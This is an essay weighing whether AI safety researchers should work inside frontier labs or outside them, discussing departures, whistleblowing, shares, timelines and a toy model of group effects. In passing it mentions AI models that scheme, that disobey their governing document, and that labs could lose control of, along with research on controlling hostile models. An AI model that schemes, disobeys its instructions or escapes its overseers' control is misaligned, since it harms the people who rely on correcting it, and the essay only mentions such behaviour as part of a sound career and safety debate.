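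Counts of departures also need to be compared with turnover among other staff. Kokotajlo estimated that the number of people at OpenAI working on AGI safety had dropped from about 30 to 16 by August 2024, a loss of 47%. Obsolete, citing the same estimate two months later, wrote that more than half had left. But OpenAI loses many staff of all kinds. Obsolete checked four papers from 2019 and 2020 and found that only five of their 29 OpenAI authors were still there, so roughly 30% had left each year. Those authors included several founders of Anthropic, so they are hardly typical. Finding out whether safety staff leave because nobody listens to them would require comparing them with engineers who joined in the same years.

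### Records that would allow a fair test

A lab could keep a log of every serious objection its safety staff raise. Each entry would state the evidence, what the staff wanted, who made the decision and what happened. Staff would have to write down the objection before the decision, because afterwards both they and executives might forget objections that reflected badly on them. Similar records could cover the computing power safety teams asked for, were promised and received, and any paper the lab held back or changed.

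The log would still not show what the lab would have done without its safety staff. If product managers also wanted to delay a model, the delay isn't evidence that the safety staff influenced the decision. Suppose both groups write down a recommendation before each launch, without seeing the other's. If they disagree on 20 of 50 launches and the safety staff prevail in eight of those, the safety staff's success rate in disagreements is 40%. Without the separate recommendations, someone might credit the safety staff with every cautious decision among the 50.

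Even this would miss some influence. Product managers who expect an objection may fix the problem before anyone raises it, so the best safety teams might have few recorded victories. Disputes also differ in importance. A team that wins 15 arguments about the wording of refusals but loses one about releasing a dangerous model has failed at its main job, despite a success rate of 94%.

The labs won't publish such logs in full, because they would contain trade secrets and descriptions of unfixed weaknesses. The external auditors that six companies have agreed to hire by the end of December could read them and publish the totals, along with the number of disputes about catastrophic risks. They could also interview people who leave, with the lab's written consent to speak freely, and check for the pattern that showed the old audits in Gujarat were unreliable, where suspiciously many readings fell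 just under the limit. If a lab's models keep scoring slightly below the level that would trigger a delay, somebody should repeat the tests.

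## Reasons researchers give for joining labs or staying outside

No lab publishes a record of its safety staff's objections, so researchers deciding whether to join one rely partly on what others have written about the same choice. How much to trust these accounts depends partly on when they were written. People who join a lab tend to explain their decision before they start, so they are predicting what working there will be like. Those who leave can write from experience, but they also have a reason to defend their decision to resign.

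### What joiners hope to gain

Bilal Chughtai's *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* (2025), written just before he joined a lab's safety team, gives one of the fullest lists of reasons. He expects access to frontier models and computing power to help most with research such as testing a new model's dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them. A commenter replied that lab infrastructure makes bigger experiments possible but small ones more of a nuisance. Chughtai lists highly theoretical work among the important research that mostly happens outside labs, so a theorist who joins one may give up freedom for access they hardly need.

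Labs also offer a shorter route from a research result to its use in a model. Before a lab uses an outside group's method, someone who works on the model has to read about it, decide it is worth changing their plans for, and apply it. If each step had a 50% chance of happening (an invented figure), labs would use one outside result in eight. Inside a lab, it is a manager's job to make the case for the researcher's work, though Chughtai warns that this doesn't always happen.

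The best reply comes from the same essay, where Chughtai argues that most promising safety agendas began outside labs and that labs took them up later. His example is the control of hostile models, which Redwood pioneered. He also expects lab recruits, unless they are quite senior, to spend most of their time speeding up someone else's agenda. A lab therefore looks like a good place to put a proven method into use, but not to start an unusual agenda.

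Chughtai also hopes to learn from skilled, experienced colleagues. But he expects newcomers' opinions to shift towards those of the people around them, and the typical lab employee may be less worried about future AI systems than the newcomers were. He acknowledges that their colleagues could be right.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy before he joined Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and he thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He still joined because the job might be the best way for him to help, and because he wanted to see how his fairly abstract ideas about alignment would work in practice.

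He raises a good objection to his own job, which is that the most dangerous models will probably disobey the document, so improving it may not help much. He answers that a model could also do terrible harm by following badly written instructions, and that the document affects other risks, such as misuse by people seeking power. He claims only that the work is worth trying.

One reader complained that Carlsmith's post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". Another thought he had weighed the arguments differently. Both have a point. His doubts are mostly about Anthropic in general, but his case for joining rests largely on how well one job suits him, so few other researchers could use it.

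### Whether insiders are heard

Many researchers who join labs hope to be working there at a critical moment. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) considers a careless lab that gives ten people a minimal budget to work on reducing the risk from misaligned models. He thinks ten thoughtful people could still reduce that risk substantially, and that outsiders could multiply their effect by preparing research for them to use.

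According to *Does this imply that fewer safety people should quit leading labs*, a discussion of the essay, the argument doesn't apply to Anthropic, because many people there would already try to implement reasonable safety techniques. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore prefer labs with few safety staff. Carlsmith, however, joined Anthropic partly because he felt more comfortable with its attitudes than with its competitors'. The lab where another careful person would add the most could easily be the least willing to listen to them, and a commenter in the same discussion doubts that such staff would have much influence at a developer in a hurry.

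Some people want to work at a lab so that they can raise the alarm if it does something dangerous in secret. Opponents of lab work doubt that a newcomer would learn enough, because labs can restrict the most important information to senior staff. Some of those senior staff already say in private that they would speak out. Going public also tends to work only once, because the lab can keep a whistleblower away from sensitive research afterwards, even if the law protects their job. If danger builds up gradually, the whistleblower has to guess when a warning would convince outsiders but still leave them time to act.

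Events in 2026 weaken these objections a little. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He was warning about the direction of the whole industry, so he didn't have to wait for a single tipping point. Almost nobody would have noticed the same posts from someone who had never worked at a lab, which counts against the view that insiders are no more likely to be heard.

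Staff can also give a warning together and keep their jobs. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the July letter asking for tools to slow AI development had 1,224 signatures by the next day, and no lab can sideline that many people. But Fortune (2026) lists Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and Meta's chief scientist among the signatories, so the letter doesn't show whether lab leaders would listen to a request they disliked.

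Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he doubts that politicians will restrain AI development while outsiders can't see frontier work, since a lab could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. Carlsmith thinks labs can support restraint from within by sharing evidence of danger. But he is wary of any plan that needs Anthropic to accept crippling commercial costs, and sharing evidence that its own product is dangerous could be expensive. Benton's position is stronger here, provided that evaluators get to see the evidence.

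### Freedom to warn and to choose the work

Resolution's founders wanted to stay free to warn people loudly if their research found only obstacles to alignment. A lab about to train a stronger model would have a reason to keep that result quiet.

The strongest reply is that people may believe a lab more readily when it warns against its own interests. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic's position in the industry makes its technical view of the danger unusually credible, and that it should choose carefully when to raise an alarm. But a researcher inside a lab may need its permission to publish such a warning. Before he joined, Carlsmith agreed that Anthropic would approve his public writing about his work there, and that he could otherwise write freely as an individual if he kept its communications staff informed. These terms are fairly generous, but they would still require approval for the kind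 of warning Resolution's founders have in mind, a discouraging result from the researcher's own project.

The founders also wanted to avoid being drawn towards the same research as everyone else. They believe that safety research at the labs has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical, and that even researchers who were promised the freedom to do something else would find it hard to use. A lab could answer that it concentrates on a few methods because they work best.

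Working outside a lab doesn't guarantee different research. A reader of Chughtai's essay asked why so many outside groups do the same kind of safety work as labs, with the same drawbacks. Another said the Redwood experiment on scheming models looked like something Anthropic might have done anyway, though perhaps not soon. Resolution's founders admit they are also concerned about their own organization being drawn towards urgent work, and plan to resist this by making the idea of a varied portfolio part of its culture.

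### How little time is left

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive affect nearly every argument here. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, wrote in the 2024 update of *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) that labs might succeed in building it "potentially in the next few decades". In September 2026 Benton wrote that AI agents smarter than any living human might arrive within a couple of years.

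Researchers often give short timelines as a reason to join a lab, as QURI's founder did. Chughtai points out that outside ideas take time to reach the people who train models. But short timelines also weaken other reasons for joining. One expert in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* notes that careful people would have less time to climb to positions of influence. The skills and reputation from a lab job are also worth less if there are few years left to use them. Jade Leung, for example, led governance work at OpenAI and later became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, a route that takes years. In *What should you do next?*, 80,000 Hours now warns lab employees that their influence "may disappear soon".

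A short AI timeline gives a specialist with a ready-to-use method a much stronger reason to join a lab than it gives a junior researcher who hopes to be senior enough to have influence by 2030.

### Whether joining helps a dangerous race

Researchers who agree on all these forecasts could still disagree about whether it is right to work for a lab. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but he says that isn't decisive. An employee usually helps an organization do whatever it is doing, so working for a harmful one is usually harmful, though he thinks a particular person's work can be an exception. Chughtai finds it reasonable to feel bad about working for a company that builds such a risky technology, even in a role that promotes safety.

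Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urges lab staff to leave in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but argues that their safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it can conflict with making the next model easier to ship.

Even if Bengio is right about that, safety researchers should leave the labs only if they would do more good elsewhere. Shlegeris's argument suggests that if half of a lab's safety researchers resigned, the lab might release the same models with fewer checks. Bengio's alternative is LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that won't scheme. It is a serious option, with more than $200 million committed by Canada and Germany, but it may not suit someone whose skill is monitoring a lab's own agents.

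Lab staff often say that somebody else would do the job anyway. If the next candidate would have done 80% as much, taking the job adds only a fifth of its good effects and a fifth of its harm. Both shrink by the same proportion, so replaceability alone can't turn a harmful job into a good one. 80,000 Hours adds that if the work is harmful, ordinary morality gives people a reason not to do it themselves.

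One reason for joining a lab, given in the comments on Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024), is that the next candidate would probably care less about safety, and that a company's shared beliefs shift with the people in it. Opponents answer that a careful engineer who is also unusually good may speed up dangerous work, and that the argument leaves out jobs outside the lab, especially in policy.

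Ellen's own complaint is that a visible safety team legitimizes the race by making it easier for a lab to recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and win customers. This is partly a factual claim, and Lazzaro (2024) gives it some support, reporting that distrust of OpenAI may have been helping rivals such as Anthropic attract researchers. The same evidence suggests that labs lose staff when they look careless, which gives them a reason to behave better.

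Carlsmith tried to limit the endorsement by publicly listing his disagreements with Anthropic. He wrote that the company might play an important part in human extinction, and that he wouldn't feel obliged to defend it. His candour helps readers of the post, but a company that lets a new employee publish such criticism also looks open, so even the criticism may improve its reputation.

Some critics think Anthropic's good intentions make the race worse. Faisal (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*, reports on an open letter of 1 December 2026 by Shaya Zarkesh, who led Anthropic's internal research infrastructure team. Zarkesh argued that the company's belief that only it will take proper precautions pushes it to stay ahead. Soares (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, is unsure whether people may build something that threatens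 everyone if they can do it more safely than their rivals, but he is confident that anyone who tries must also do everything they can to change the circumstances that seem to force them to.

Researchers disagree about joining labs partly because they disagree about how hard the technical problem of AI safety is. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic looks great if competence and concern for safety are enough to solve the problem, but that things look grim for everyone if it is much harder than that. Someone who changed their mind about the difficulty could go from admiring safety staff at labs to wanting them to quit without changing any moral belief.

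### Pay, shares and friends

Another reader told Chughtai that the main reason for working at a lab is money and status. Chughtai answered that he had covered both under career benefits. Neither he nor Carlsmith says how much he would earn, so readers can't judge how strong the financial incentive was.

Shares affect decisions to stay as well as decisions to join. If a lab grants a researcher $2 million in shares that vest evenly over four years, a researcher who develops doubts and leaves after one year gives up $1.5 million. Chughtai worries most about key decision makers, whose judgement about a release could affect the value of their own shares. Carlsmith plans to manage his finances so that he can afford to leave. He also points out that he already owned AI-related stocks, and people outside labs can have the same conflict of interest.

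Outsiders have other interests. Bengio is recruiting for LawZero, and Resolution's founders explained the value of independence while raising money for an independent organization. 80,000 Hours lists lab jobs on its job board. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, and it discloses Holden Karnofsky's ties to both Coefficient Giving and Anthropic. These interests don't refute anyone's argument, but they are a reason to give more weight to concessions, such as Bengio's that insiders have better access and Carlsmith's that he is adding to an unhealthy concentration of talent.

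Friendships may change people's views more than money does, because their influence is harder to notice. One of the anonymous experts could easily imagine someone who joins a lab to learn, makes friends with AI researchers, and ends up dismissing the risk without hearing any argument they would have accepted beforehand. The expert recommends keeping friends who worry about it. Carlsmith published his main views at length before he joined, which is an unusual safeguard. Anyone can compare them with what he writes later, though a change could also mean he has learned something.

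There doesn't seem to be a survey that asks safety researchers whether they would rather work inside a lab or outside, so it is hard to tell whether these writers are typical. The closest is *Anonymous advice*, for which 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether those who want to reduce AI risk should take jobs that make AI more capable. Only 11 answered, and they disagreed. If six of the 11 had been in favour, for example, the share among all 22 could still have been anywhere from 27% to 77%, depending on the views of those who didn't answer. 80,000 Hours had also picked people it knew to have a range of views, so the disagreement partly reflects how it chose them.

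Job applications don't reveal preferences very well either. Chughtai says far more people want to join lab safety teams than the teams can hire, but labs also pay better. A useful survey would ask where people would work if the pay were equal, then ask the same people again a few years later.

### One person's choice and a whole organization's

Nearly all this advice is for individuals, and it can mislead a board. One expert who answered 80,000 Hours pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in 2021. One more person advancing AI would add only about 1/6,000 to the effort, but what that person learned could benefit safety much more. The expert added that this reasoning fails for big actors such as labs and funders. It also gets weaker as more people follow it, which is a problem for a careers organization with a large audience.

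A team's research may be roughly the sum of its members' work, but some of the team's other benefits last only while enough members stay. In an imaginary group of eight researchers, each does work worth 1 a year outside a lab and would do work worth 1.3 inside one. The group also speaks publicly, trains newcomers and gives people a place to work outside the labs. These benefits are together worth 4 as long as at least five researchers remain.

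| Researchers who have moved | Research | Voice, training and outside jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 4 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 4 | 12.9 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 0 | 9.2 |
| 8 | 10.4 | 0 | 10.4 |

The first three moves each do some good. The fourth adds 0.3 but destroys 4, though the person making it may not know that it differs from the others. After that, the remaining four researchers also do more good by leaving than by staying. The field can therefore end up worse off than before even if everyone follows sensible personal advice.

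An individual can treat a move to a lab as an experiment. Carlsmith wasn't sure he was right to join Anthropic, and says he will leave if it turns out to be a mistake. An organization can't easily undo a move, so it needs to be much more confident before it makes one.

Labs rely on outside groups for trained people as well as for new ideas. Anyone good enough to get a research job at a lab can probably already do good research elsewhere, and many people learn to do so in a smaller group. If labs absorb too many of those groups, they will eventually have fewer good candidates to hire.

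Researchers who want to leave a lab also need outside employers. One of the anonymous experts would be most excited by a researcher who had spent time both at labs and outside them, because each gives an important perspective. Benton could leave Anthropic and keep working on the same dangers because METR hired him. If METR's staff had all moved into Anthropic a year earlier, he would have had one fewer outside employer to choose from.
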